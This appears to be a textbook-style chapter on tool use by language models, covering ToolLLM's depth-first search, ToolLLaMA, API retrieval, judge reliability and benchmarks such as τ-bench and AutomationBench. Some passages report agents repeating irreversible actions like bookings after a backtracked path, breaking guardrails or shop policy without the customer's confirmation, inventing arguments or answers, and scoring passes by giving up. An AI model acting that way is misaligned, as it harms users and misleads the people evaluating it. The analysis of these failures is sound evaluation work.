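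ChatGPT solved only about a third of the requests with ReAct in a preliminary test, so Qin and colleagues developed a depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT). The tree starts from the request, and each branch is a call the model could make next. Each node is the state after a call, which the model receives as the transcript so far. ReAct follows a single path down this tree. A depth-first search also follows one path at a time, but when the path fails, it goes back to the most recent state that still allows another option.

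Suppose a user asks for Saturday's weather in Bergen. The `forecast` API accepts only numeric city codes, which a second API, `find_city`, can supply. In this made-up example, the search allows two different calls from each state:

```
Request: Saturday's weather in Bergen
├── 1. forecast("Bergen")           error: invalid code
│   ├── 2. forecast("BERGEN")       same error, gives up
│   └── 3. forecast("Bergen, NO")   same error, gives up
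└── 4. find_city("Bergen")          code 4471
    └── 5. forecast(4471)           rain, then final answer
```

The model makes call 1 and gets an error. It changes the spelling in call 2, gets the same error and gives up. The scaffold then cuts the transcript back to the state after call 1 and runs the model again, adding a note that the earlier attempts failed, a list of the actions already tried from this state, and an instruction to choose a different one.

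Call 3 fails too, and the model gives up again. The state after call 1 has now used both of its options, so the scaffold goes back to the original request and lists call 1 as already tried. This time the model looks up the city code, and the forecast works. The solved example that goes into the dataset contains calls 4 and 5 and the final answer. In simplified form, the search works like this:

```
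search(state):
    repeat up to 2 times:
        prompt = transcript up to this state
        if the model has already tried actions here:
            add those actions and "choose a different one"
        action = model(prompt)
        if action is final_answer: return the answer
        if action is give_up: return failure
        result = run(action)
        answer = search(state + action + result)
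        if there is an answer: return it
    return failure
```

The numbers in the tree show the order in which the search visits the nodes. In this order, called a pre-order traversal, the search visits a node, then everything below it, then the next alternative beside it.

A more conventional depth-first search would generate several possible calls at every state, have the model rank them and follow the best. With four candidates, a single step would take four model runs to write them and up to five more to compare them in pairs. Qin and colleagues noticed that the candidate ranked highest was often the one the model had written first. DFSDT therefore skips the ranking and generates a second option only if the first one fails. If the model never gives up on a path, DFSDT works the same way as ReAct and takes the same number of runs.

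ToolLLM also considers breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one level before going deeper. But a training example needs only one working chain of calls, and a depth-first search can stop as soon as it finds one.

Depth-first search is slow to correct an early mistake, because it reconsiders the most recent choices first. In the example, the first call was wrong, and the search made two more calls below it before trying something else. With two options per state and paths of up to five calls, it could make 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 calls before replacing a bad first one. The model can reduce this number by giving up on a path early, so the number of calls depends heavily on how well it recognises a dead end.

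### How much the search helped

Because DFSDT uses more runs of the model than ReAct, Qin and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by repeating ReAct until it had used as much computation as DFSDT. A request passed if any of the attempts succeeded. The table gives the percentage of requests that passed with ChatGPT.

| Method | One tool | One category | One collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
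| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct, repeated at equal cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

DFSDT beat repeated ReAct by 8.6 points with one tool and by 28.2 points with several tools from one collection. There are two likely reasons. DFSDT can keep early calls that worked, while a fresh ReAct attempt discards them. DFSDT also shows the model what it has already tried, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake than in a fresh attempt. The experiment does not separate these effects.

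The search also produced more training data. Qin and colleagues ran DFSDT on all of the roughly 197,000 requests and kept 126,486 solved examples, which contain 469,585 real API calls. Applying the pass rates in the table to the number of requests of each type gives almost exactly this number of examples. By the same calculation, ReAct would have produced about 74,000 examples and repeated ReAct about 94,000.

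ChatGPT also judged which attempts passed, and the rules sometimes gave an agent credit for giving up. Guo and colleagues used only solvable requests and a stronger judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Search still raised the average score from 46.6% to 63.0% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 53.1% to 60.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

An independent comparison, *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024), found that DFSDT had an even larger average gain over ReAct, about 31 points, but at a substantially higher cost. An open model from DeepSeek also made up tool names much more often when it used DFSDT.

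DFSDT's gain over ReAct was much smaller in a later test with equal budgets. In *ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o passed 52.4% of ToolBench requests with ReAct and 54.9% with DFSDT. It passed 61.3% with the paper's own method, in which a model scores each call before and after it runs. A stronger model may have less need to start again from an earlier state, but the tests differ in too many ways to show this.

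### Calls that can't be taken back

DFSDT can return to an earlier point in the transcript, but it can't undo what an API call has already changed. This doesn't matter for a weather lookup, which changes nothing. But suppose an agent books a hotel, finds no flights on those dates and abandons that path. The scaffold removes the booking from the transcript and tries another path, but the hotel still has the reservation, and the agent may book a second one. Sent emails and payments cause the same problem.

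The list of earlier actions does not fully prevent this, because it includes only what the model tried from the state the search has returned to. If the agent booked the hotel three calls further down the abandoned path, the new prompt doesn't include that booking.

ToolLLM tells the model in its prompt that state changes are "irreversible" and that it cannot return to an earlier state. This is a reasonable warning about the world, but it is false for the search, which routinely returns to earlier states.

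Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) later made this assumption explicit in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. They pointed out that a program can return a language model to any earlier step by copying the earlier text back into its prompt, and they limited their method, LATS, to tasks where going back is feasible.

Web pages are harder to restore than text. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4o search through possible actions on simulated websites, which raised its success rate on one benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4%. According to *WebOperator* (2025), the *Tree Search* agent returned to an earlier state by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led there. This is possible on a private copy of a website, but a user can't reset a real shop's website.

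WebOperator instead replays the actions in a second browser tab and checks each page against a saved snapshot. If a page no longer matches, it stops and leaves the main tab unchanged. This makes going back safer, but WebOperator still can't undo destructive actions, which change stored data and may have no inverse. In *Clearing the Fog* (2026), agents in a simulated shop go back with the site's own back button, which also works only for steps the site lets a customer reverse.

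DFSDT treats every call as if the agent could undo it. A simple precaution would be to let the agent try read-only calls freely and have a person approve the rest. ToolBench's documentation would help because it records each API's HTTP method. By convention, GET requests only read data, while POST requests can change it. Not every developer follows this convention, so the method doesn't guarantee that a call is read-only.

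### Other ways to search

Three other methods from 2023 also give a model more than one attempt. One of them, Reflexion, has the model write a note about why its attempt failed and start over with that note in the prompt. The model doesn't keep the part of the attempt that worked.

Tree of Thoughts, which shares several authors with ReAct, searches through reasoning steps instead of tool calls. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model proposes and evaluates the steps, while a separate program tracks the tree and decides when to return to an earlier step. Qin and colleagues argue that its test problems, such as combining four numbers to make 24, are simple enough to solve by brute force, but an agent can make endless different API calls.

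LATS combines this kind of search with ReAct's tool calls. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances returning to paths that have scored well against trying ones it has rarely visited. With GPT-3.5, it doubled ReAct's performance on HotpotQA, but in that test the environment had the correct answer and could give the search feedback on whether it had succeeded, which ordinary users can't do.

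All these methods need a reliable way to tell good paths from bad ones. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that search can fail when evaluation errors accumulate, so exploring more paths is not enough. DFSDT avoids scoring every step, but still relies on the model to decide when to give up on a path.

Researchers still use explicit search, but reasoning models now do some of the searching themselves. *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) anticipated this by having models write out an entire search in their answer, with no program controlling it. For depth-first search, this method was most effective with GPT-4 and worked examples, and less suitable for smaller models. Reasoning models can drop one approach and try another within a single chain of thought. In an ordinary ReAct loop, they can also respond to a failed call by making a different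 one, without the scaffold returning to an earlier state.

For some tasks, access to information seems to matter more than an elaborate structure. *PoTRE* (2026) compares four agent designs, all using the reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Without web search, the simplest design, a single chain of reasoning, scored lowest at 40.7%. With web search, it scored 55.3%, close to the other three, which scored between 55.2% and 57.2%.

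Explicit search can still help by keeping failed attempts out of the model's context. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model saves its progress at intervals with a short summary. It later reads all the summaries and chooses which saved state to resume, whereas DFSDT imposes a fixed order. The scaffold then restores only the path to that state and, in programming tasks, a snapshot of the code. After reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 48.8% on a set of difficult research questions with this method and 41.5% with ReAct, under the same context limit. Larger models with longer context windows may benefit less.

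### Training ToolLLaMA

ToolLLM also uses the search to produce training data. A survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describes this general approach as a way to build the results of a compute-intensive search into a model's parameters. The model can then make some of the right choices without repeating the search.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the 126,486 solved examples. Each example was a conversation in which the model's turns contained a thought and an API call, and the replies contained the API's response. LLaMA-2 had no function calling, so the researchers put the documentation for the available APIs in the prompt as plain text. They went through the data twice, in batches of 64.

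LLaMA-2's context window of 4,096 tokens was too small for this data, because a few long API responses could fill it. The researchers doubled the limit to 8,192 with positional interpolation. The model uses a number to represent each token's position, and its original training covered only numbers up to the old limit. Positional interpolation divides every position by two, so the 6,000th token gets the number 3,000, which is within that range. This halves the distance between tokens, and the model adapts to the closer spacing during fine-tuning.

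The researchers also shortened long API responses. Each API returns its data in a fixed format, so ChatGPT could identify the unimportant fields from one example response. When a response exceeds 1,024 tokens, the scaffold removes those fields. If it is still too long, the scaffold keeps only the first 1,024 tokens. Four responses of that length take up half the context window. The researchers judged that the shortened responses kept the important information, but cutting off the end of a long list could remove the item a user wants.

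ToolLLaMA was trained only on the successful path in each tree. In the Bergen example, its training data would include the lookup of the city code but not the three failed calls before it. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this for wasting useful information. Its method pairs successful and failed decisions from the same tree and trains the model to prefer the successful ones.

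Training on successful paths probably also gave ToolLLaMA little practice in recognising when to give up, even though DFSDT depends on this. Even after fine-tuning on the results of searches, the model still did much better when it could search, passing 66.7% of the test requests with DFSDT and 29.0% with ReAct.

### Choosing a few APIs from thousands

A model can use an API only if the API's documentation is in the prompt. Even at 100 tokens per API, documentation for all 16,464 would take more than 1.6 million tokens, about 200 times ToolLLaMA's context window. So the tool retriever selects five APIs for each request.

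Like Auto-GPT's memory search, ToolLLM's API retriever compares embeddings. It compares the embedding of the request with the embedding of each API's documentation. The main difference is that Qin and colleagues trained the embedding model, a small language model called BERT-base, for this task.

The researchers used contrastive training, which shows a model both matching and non-matching pairs of requests and APIs. The matching pairs came from ChatGPT, which had listed the relevant APIs for each request it invented. For the non-matching pairs, the researchers combined the same requests with other APIs. Training moves the embeddings of a request and an API closer together if they match and further apart if they don't. The Bergen request should end up close to `forecast` and `find_city` and far from an API for cat facts, although it names none of them.

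The researchers measured the results with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant results near the top of a list. If an API is either relevant or not, the score for the first k results is

DCG@k = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + … + rₖ/log₂(k + 1)

where rᵢ is 1 if the result in position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. NDCG@k divides this by the highest score possible for that request. For example, if a request has two relevant APIs and they appear first and third among five results, the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@5 is 0.92, or 92 on the scale of 100 that the researchers used. NDCG@1 is simpler, and amounts to the percentage of requests for which the top result is relevant.

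| Retriever | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's general-purpose embedding model | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| ToolLLM's retriever | 78.0 | 84.9 |

BM25's low score is unsurprising, since ChatGPT was told not to name the APIs in the requests it wrote. ToolLLM's retriever did best on requests that needed a single tool, with an NDCG@1 of 84.2, and worst on those that needed several tools from one category, with 68.2.

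The comparison favours ToolLLM's retriever, the only one trained on requests that ChatGPT invented in the same way as the test requests. It may do less well with requests from real users. But the scores may also understate its usefulness, because they count an API as irrelevant if ChatGPT did not list it, even if it would work just as well. When ToolLLaMA received the retriever's top five APIs instead of the ones chosen for each request, its pass rate was about the same, at 67.3%. Qin and colleagues say this is because the retriever sometimes found a better API than the intended one.

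### Gorilla, API-Bank and ToolAlpaca

Qin and colleagues compare ToolBench with several other tool-use datasets built in the same year, including APIBench, which Patil, Zhang and colleagues used to train the model Gorilla in their 2023 paper of the same name.

| | ToolBench | APIBench (Gorilla) | API-Bank | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs | 16,464 | 1,645 | 53 | 400 |
| Examples | 126,486 | 17,002 | 274 | 3,938 |
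| Real API calls | 469,585 | 0 | 568 | 0 |
| Requests that need several tools | Yes | No | No | No |
| Includes choosing from a large set of APIs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

API-Bank has real responses and tasks with several steps, but only 53 APIs. ToolAlpaca covers more APIs, but its examples are simulated, so a model trained on them doesn't have to cope with the errors and unexpected results that live services return.

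Gorilla is the closest to ToolLLM in its use of retrieval, but its task is much narrower. Each of its 1,645 APIs loads a machine-learning model from one of three online libraries. If a user asks for a model that turns recorded speech into text, Gorilla writes the single line of code that loads a suitable one, so it doesn't need to plan a sequence of calls or react to a result. GPT-4 wrote the requests, starting from 18 examples made by hand.

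This makes its answers easier to check. Patil and colleagues compare the structure of the generated code with the APIs in their dataset, without running it. A call that matches none of them counts as a hallucination. ToolLLM can't check against a fixed answer, because many chains of calls may fulfil the same request and the APIs' responses change over time.

Gorilla's experiments also show that adding a retriever can hurt a model that was not trained with one. A version trained without documentation in its prompts did much worse when a retriever supplied some during testing, because the documentation was often for the wrong API. The researchers also trained a version with retrieved documentation in its prompts, to help it adapt when an API changed.

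Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on Gorilla's benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's APIs. When both models received the correct documentation, ToolLLaMA wrote the right call for 88.8% of requests in the Hugging Face library, compared with 89.3% for the version of Gorilla trained with retrieval. In the other two libraries, it trailed by about 6 to 7 percentage points. ToolLLaMA had learned to use unfamiliar documentation fairly well, although specialised training still had an advantage. The researchers could not test Gorilla on ToolBench because Gorilla cannot handle ToolBench's longer tasks.

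The names of these datasets are easy to confuse. Besides APIBench and API-Bank, there is a second ToolBench, by Xu and colleagues, with eight tools and 232 APIs. *ToolChain* (2023), which describes another search method for API calls, used that smaller dataset, so its ToolBench results are not comparable with ToolLLM's.

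## What do ToolLLM's scores show, and how is tool use tested now?

On ToolLLM's own test, ToolLLaMA did about as well as ChatGPT, the model that produced its training examples, but only when it used search. It fell well behind when other researchers repeated the test with more stable tools and a stronger judge. Newer tests mostly check what an agent has changed in a database, and some check whether it succeeds every time it repeats a task.

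### How ToolEval scores an attempt

ToolLLM has no fixed answers to check against, so its evaluator, ToolEval, has ChatGPT judge each attempt at least four times and takes the majority verdict. ToolEval's pass rate is the percentage of requests the agent completes within a limited budget. Its win rate is how often ChatGPT prefers the agent's attempt to one by ChatGPT with ReAct, counting a tie as half a win.

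If one attempt passed and the other failed, the one that passed wins automatically. If both passed or both failed, the judge compares how complete and accurate the final answers are, how well they explain any failure, and how far each attempt got. Trying more of the useful APIs and repeating fewer calls also count in an attempt's favor.

### The 2023 results

The table gives average percentage scores over six groups of test requests. DFSDT is the search method that lets a model abandon a failed sequence of calls. Text-Davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model, and Vicuna and Alpaca are versions of LLaMA trained for general conversation.

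| Model | Pass rate, ReAct | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, ReAct | Win rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | – | 64.3 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search added 37.7 points to ToolLLaMA's pass rate, 24.6 to ChatGPT's and 13.9 to GPT-4's. With a single line of calls, ToolLLaMA was 11 points behind ChatGPT, so it caught up only because search let it try again. With search, it passed slightly more requests than ChatGPT but had a lower win rate. Search did not help Vicuna and Alpaca, which were not fine-tuned for tool use and passed nothing with either method.

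Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on tools that were not in its training data. On single-tool requests, its pass rate was 57.0% with familiar tools, 61.0% with new tools from a familiar category and 62.0% with tools from a new category. ChatGPT, which had no training on ToolBench, also did better on the second and third groups (65.0% and 60.5%) than on the first (54.5%), so the requests in those groups were probably easier. Each group had only 200 requests, so differences of a few points are unreliable. Still, ToolLLaMA did not do much worse on unfamiliar tools, which suggests that it had learned to work from documentation.

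On APIBench, ToolLLaMA came close to Gorilla when both had the correct documentation, but both did far worse when a retriever had to find it. On Hugging Face requests, accuracy fell from almost 90% to 16.8% for ToolLLaMA and 15.7% for the version of Gorilla trained with retrieval. The comparison with retrievers is not quite fair, because ToolLLaMA used ToolLLM's own retriever and Gorilla used BM25, but both models had much more trouble when the right API had to be found than when they only had to write the call.

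### What counted as a pass

ToolEval's judge first decides whether the available APIs can fulfil the request. If they can't, the agent passes by giving up or declining to answer. Even on a solvable request, it can pass by giving up after trying all the APIs and getting nothing useful.

Under these rules, the pass rate combines solved requests with excused failures. That is partly reasonable, because an agent that admits it can't find Saturday's forecast is better than one that invents it. But the rules may also favour search, since an agent that keeps trying different calls is more likely to have tried every API before it gives up.

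The rules could also help explain why ToolLLaMA did slightly better with retrieved APIs than with the supposedly correct ones. If the retriever returned only irrelevant APIs, the judge could label the request unsolvable and pass an agent that gave up. The retriever may also have sometimes found better APIs. Retrieval didn't help consistently, though. It raised the pass rate by 7 points in one group of requests and lowered it by 8.5 in another.

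ChatGPT's verdicts matched those of human raters 87.1% of the time on whether an attempt passed, and 80.3% of the time on which of two attempts was better. About one pass verdict in eight was therefore different from the human one, while ToolLLaMA's lead over ChatGPT was only 1.9 points. Random errors would largely cancel out, but some errors may have been systematic. ToolLLaMA was trained on attempts that ChatGPT had both made and approved, so it may have picked up a style that ChatGPT tended to approve. ChatGPT had also written the test requests.

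The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Experts often disagreed about which attempt was better, because some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs and others wanted the agent to check a fact with several.

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues tested how stable the judge was. They ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 requests three times with a single line of calls and three times with search. The average pass rate was 34% without search and 51% with it, but the number of requests the judge marked as solved rose only from about 18 to 20 per run. The number it marked as unsolvable rose from about 31 to 60 per run, although the requests were identical. Requests marked unsolvable counted as passes, so this increase could account for about 15 points of the 17-point rise in the pass rate.

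Guo and colleagues also had three people label samples of the judge's decisions. GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time about whether an answer solved the request and 56% of the time about which of two answers was better. GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% and 78% of the time. These figures come from only 50 decisions of each kind, but they are well below the agreement that Qin and colleagues reported for ChatGPT.

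### When the tools stop working

ToolBench relied on thousands of online services that its developers did not control. When Guo and colleagues repeated part of the original test, ToolLLaMA's pass rate with search fell from 57.0% to 34.0%, while ChatGPT's hardly changed, from 54.5% to 53.2%.

The researchers found that only 44.4% of calls to ToolBench's APIs succeeded, but this figure makes the services look less stable than they were. Of the 8,095 APIs the researchers classed as unavailable, 4,247 failed because of errors in ToolBench's processed documentation, which they then fixed. About 30% of all APIs failed for other reasons, such as a lost connection, a changed parameter or refused access.

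Other collections of live APIs have had similar problems. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, started with 49,937 APIs, about half of them from RapidAPI. They tested the APIs every week while building their dataset and kept only 3,571, about 7%. They also note that ToolLLM's results are harder to reproduce because its APIs need access keys and have usage limits.

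Guo and colleagues built StableToolBench to make the results repeatable. Its virtual server handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for a saved response to the same call.
2. If there isn't one, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response, based on the documentation and up to five real examples.
4. The server saves the new response for next time.

To test the virtual server, the researchers disabled half of the tools that still worked. GPT-4 with search scored 69.7% before and 69.9% after. Without the virtual server, disabling working tools lowered scores considerably.

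Three people who compared real and simulated responses had trouble telling them apart. But a simulated weather service can return a believable temperature that is wrong. StableToolBench can therefore test whether an agent chooses suitable calls and uses the responses, but it often can't test whether the final answer is true. Benchmarks built on MCP, an open standard for connecting models to tools, also have to use either live services, which may change, or copies, which may be unrealistic.

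With only solvable requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, ToolLLaMA no longer matched ChatGPT.

| Model | Single line of calls (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 33.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 48.2 | 58.5 |

Search added 12.7 points to ToolLLaMA's score, about a third of what it added in the original test. Qin and colleagues showed that a small open model could learn to use many unfamiliar APIs, but their claim that it performed about as well as ChatGPT does not hold up.

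Researchers still use StableToolBench, for example in *ParaTool* (2026). A follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), adds a score for whether the final answer fully meets the request. A small model trained for this purpose assigns the score, and its scores matched those of two human annotators 88.3% of the time. However, the model receives only the request and the answer, so the score doesn't show whether the agent based the answer on API responses or made it up.

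### Checking the result instead of the answer

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, from the group behind Gorilla, checks the tool calls themselves instead of relying on a model's verdict. It is a standard test of whether models write accurate calls, and its third version added conversations with several turns. *ParaTool* leaves out the leaderboard's two easiest categories because the requests in them name the tool. An agent can also write several correct calls without finishing the task.

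Another option is to check what the agent has changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service in a simulated shop and airline. The paper, from the company Sierra, has the same first author as ReAct. GPT-4 plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The right outcome is to return the bottle and change nothing else. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

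r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent gave the customer the required information. Otherwise each is 0. The conversation can take any course, so the researchers don't need a model to judge it.

This works only if each task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for ambiguities, but missed some. When they examined 40 failures by GPT-4o, they traced four to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In more than half of the other 36, the agent had entered the wrong details in a call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information.

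The airline tasks had bigger problems. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Anthropic's early tests of its thinking tool used these tasks before Sierra corrected them, which is another reason to be cautious about the 20-point gain.

The scaffold can also invalidate test results. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

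The final state of a database doesn't show everything an agent did, either. If an agent returns Davis's water bottle without asking her to confirm, it breaks the shop's policy but still passes. When the right response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing may also leave the database in the correct state.

Other benchmarks also check for side effects. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld, in which agents write programs to operate nine simulated apps through 457 APIs. AppWorld's automatic tests check that the agent completed the task and made no unintended changes.

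### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the next customer with the same request. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this, pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeds 80% of the time on every task and the attempts are independent, then

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

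An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 99%. This measure is useful for programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution, but less so for customer service, where a later success may not undo an earlier mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight. ToolLLM's score for repeated runs of ReAct was a form of pass@k.

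To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or about 21%. Calculating (6/8)⁴ instead gives about 32%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

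In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks consistently and did much worse on others.

Current models can also rank differently depending on the measure. *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests how well agents answer questions using spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts at each of 80 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass^5, solving 62.5% of tasks on all five attempts. Inkling 2 Small had the highest average success rate, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini solved the most tasks at least once, at 91.3%. Inkling 2 Mini might suit a user who can check every answer, but Astra would be a better choice otherwise.

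### Scores in 2026

Sierra has made τ-bench harder twice. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added 114 technical-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) calls this a "dual-control" test, because the agent may have to guide the customer instead of doing everything itself. The test no longer separates the best models, as the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%.

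Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, launched in March 2026, added a banking test in which the agent must search 698 company documents. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the best result was still 40%, so finding the right information was only part of the difficulty.

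Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. Some of the increase may not reflect better models, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test version and grading models in August.

τ³-bench also includes spoken conversations with background noise, interruptions and poor phone connections. According to Sierra, the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best models working in text. If an agent mishears a name or email address, it may be unable to identify the customer, and the rest of the task then fails.

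AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, comes closer to ToolLLM's aim of having agents choose among many unfamiliar APIs. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 office tasks across 40 simulated applications, including versions of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Agents have to find the APIs they need, and some of the records they find are irrelevant or misleading. The tasks are private, so developers can't train their models on them.

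An automatic check of the final data determines the score. Each task has objectives and guardrails. Guardrails are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. The agent earns partial credit for completed objectives, but scores zero on the task if it breaks any guardrail.

Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5% in September. These scores include partial credit, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of tasks.

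Gemini 4 Neon currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. It completes 94% of objectives when the scoring ignores guardrails, so it probably loses more points for breaking rules than for leaving work unfinished. Counting violations alone would be misleading, since Gemma 3 27B, a much weaker model, averages zero violations, presumably because it changes very little. The benchmark runs each task only once, so it doesn't measure how consistently a model follows the rules.

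## How do models call tools today, and choose among thousands of them?

Developers now usually describe each tool in a fixed format, and the model returns its calls as structured data. Many of these descriptions come from outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If there are too many tools to list in the prompt, the model can search for the ones it needs. If a task needs many calls, the model can write a short program to make them. These methods can prevent most of the formatting errors that Auto-GPT had to repair, but a correctly formatted call may still contain the wrong information.

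### One weather lookup in four forms

Suppose a user asks for Saturday's weather in Bergen, and a tool named `get_weather` accepts the name of a city and a day. In ReAct, the model would call it with a line of text:

```
Action 1: get_weather[Bergen, Saturday]
```

The scaffold has to stop the model before it makes up an observation, then split the line into a name and arguments. If the model writes "I will check the weather in Bergen" instead of a tool call, the scaffold finds nothing to run. Even a line in the right format can be ambiguous. Given `get_weather[Bergen, Norway, Saturday]`, a simple parser would take "Norway" to be the day.

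Auto-GPT's JSON avoids this by labelling the arguments:

```json
{
  "thoughts": {"text": "I need the forecast for Bergen."},
  "command": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "args": {"city": "Bergen", "day": "Saturday"}
  }
}
```

The prompt has to explain the format, and the scaffold has to parse the reply and sometimes repair it. A missing bracket or an extra sentence before the JSON can cause parsing to fail. The model can also name a command that doesn't exist.

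With function calling, the developer declares the tool separately from the conversation:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the forecast for a city on a given day",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "day": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday",
                       "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]}
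    },
    "required": ["city", "day"]
  }
}
```

The model's call then arrives in its own field, apart from any text for the user:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Bergen", "day": "Saturday"}}
```

The scaffold only has to run the named function and return the result. A valid call with an invented argument is harder to catch than an invalid call. If the user asks about Saturday's weather without naming a place, the model should ask where, but it may fill in "Oslo" because the tool requires a city.

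The model can also write a program:

```python
report = get_weather("Bergen", "Saturday")
print(report["rain_mm"])
```

If the model calls tools by writing code, the scaffold needs somewhere to run the code and a way to connect the function in the code to the real tool. Because the program might crash, run forever or delete files, the scaffold should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything outside. A program isn't worth the trouble for one lookup, but it is useful for many.

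### Function calling

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023, the month before ToolLLM appeared. It fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a request needed one of the developer's functions and to reply with JSON that matched that function's declaration (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). The declarations use JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields the JSON can contain, what type of value each takes and which are required.

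The developer's program still runs the function and sends back the result, so the loop is the same as before. In *OpenAI*, a short post from the same day, Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The main change was that the model had learned the format in training, while Auto-GPT had to explain it in every prompt.

The function doesn't have to exist, because the developer may want only the arguments the model writes. For example, OpenAI suggested declaring a function that takes a list of people's names and birthdays, then giving the model a Wikipedia article to extract them from.

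ToolLLM was an early user, since Qin and colleagues declared each API to ChatGPT as a function when they built their dataset.

### Forcing the output to fit a schema

Fine-tuning makes a valid call likely but doesn't guarantee one. A scaffold that controls how the model's tokens are chosen can go further. It turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens can come next at each point. Before choosing a token, it sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero and rescales the rest:

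p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u)

For example, suppose the model has written everything up to the value of "day", and that each word is a single token. The model gives "Saturday" a probability of 0.50, "tomorrow" 0.30 and "Sunday" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over words that aren't days. The schema allows only the seven names of days, which rules out "tomorrow" and the other words. Dividing by the remaining total of 0.55 raises "Saturday" to about 0.91 and "Sunday" to about 0.09.

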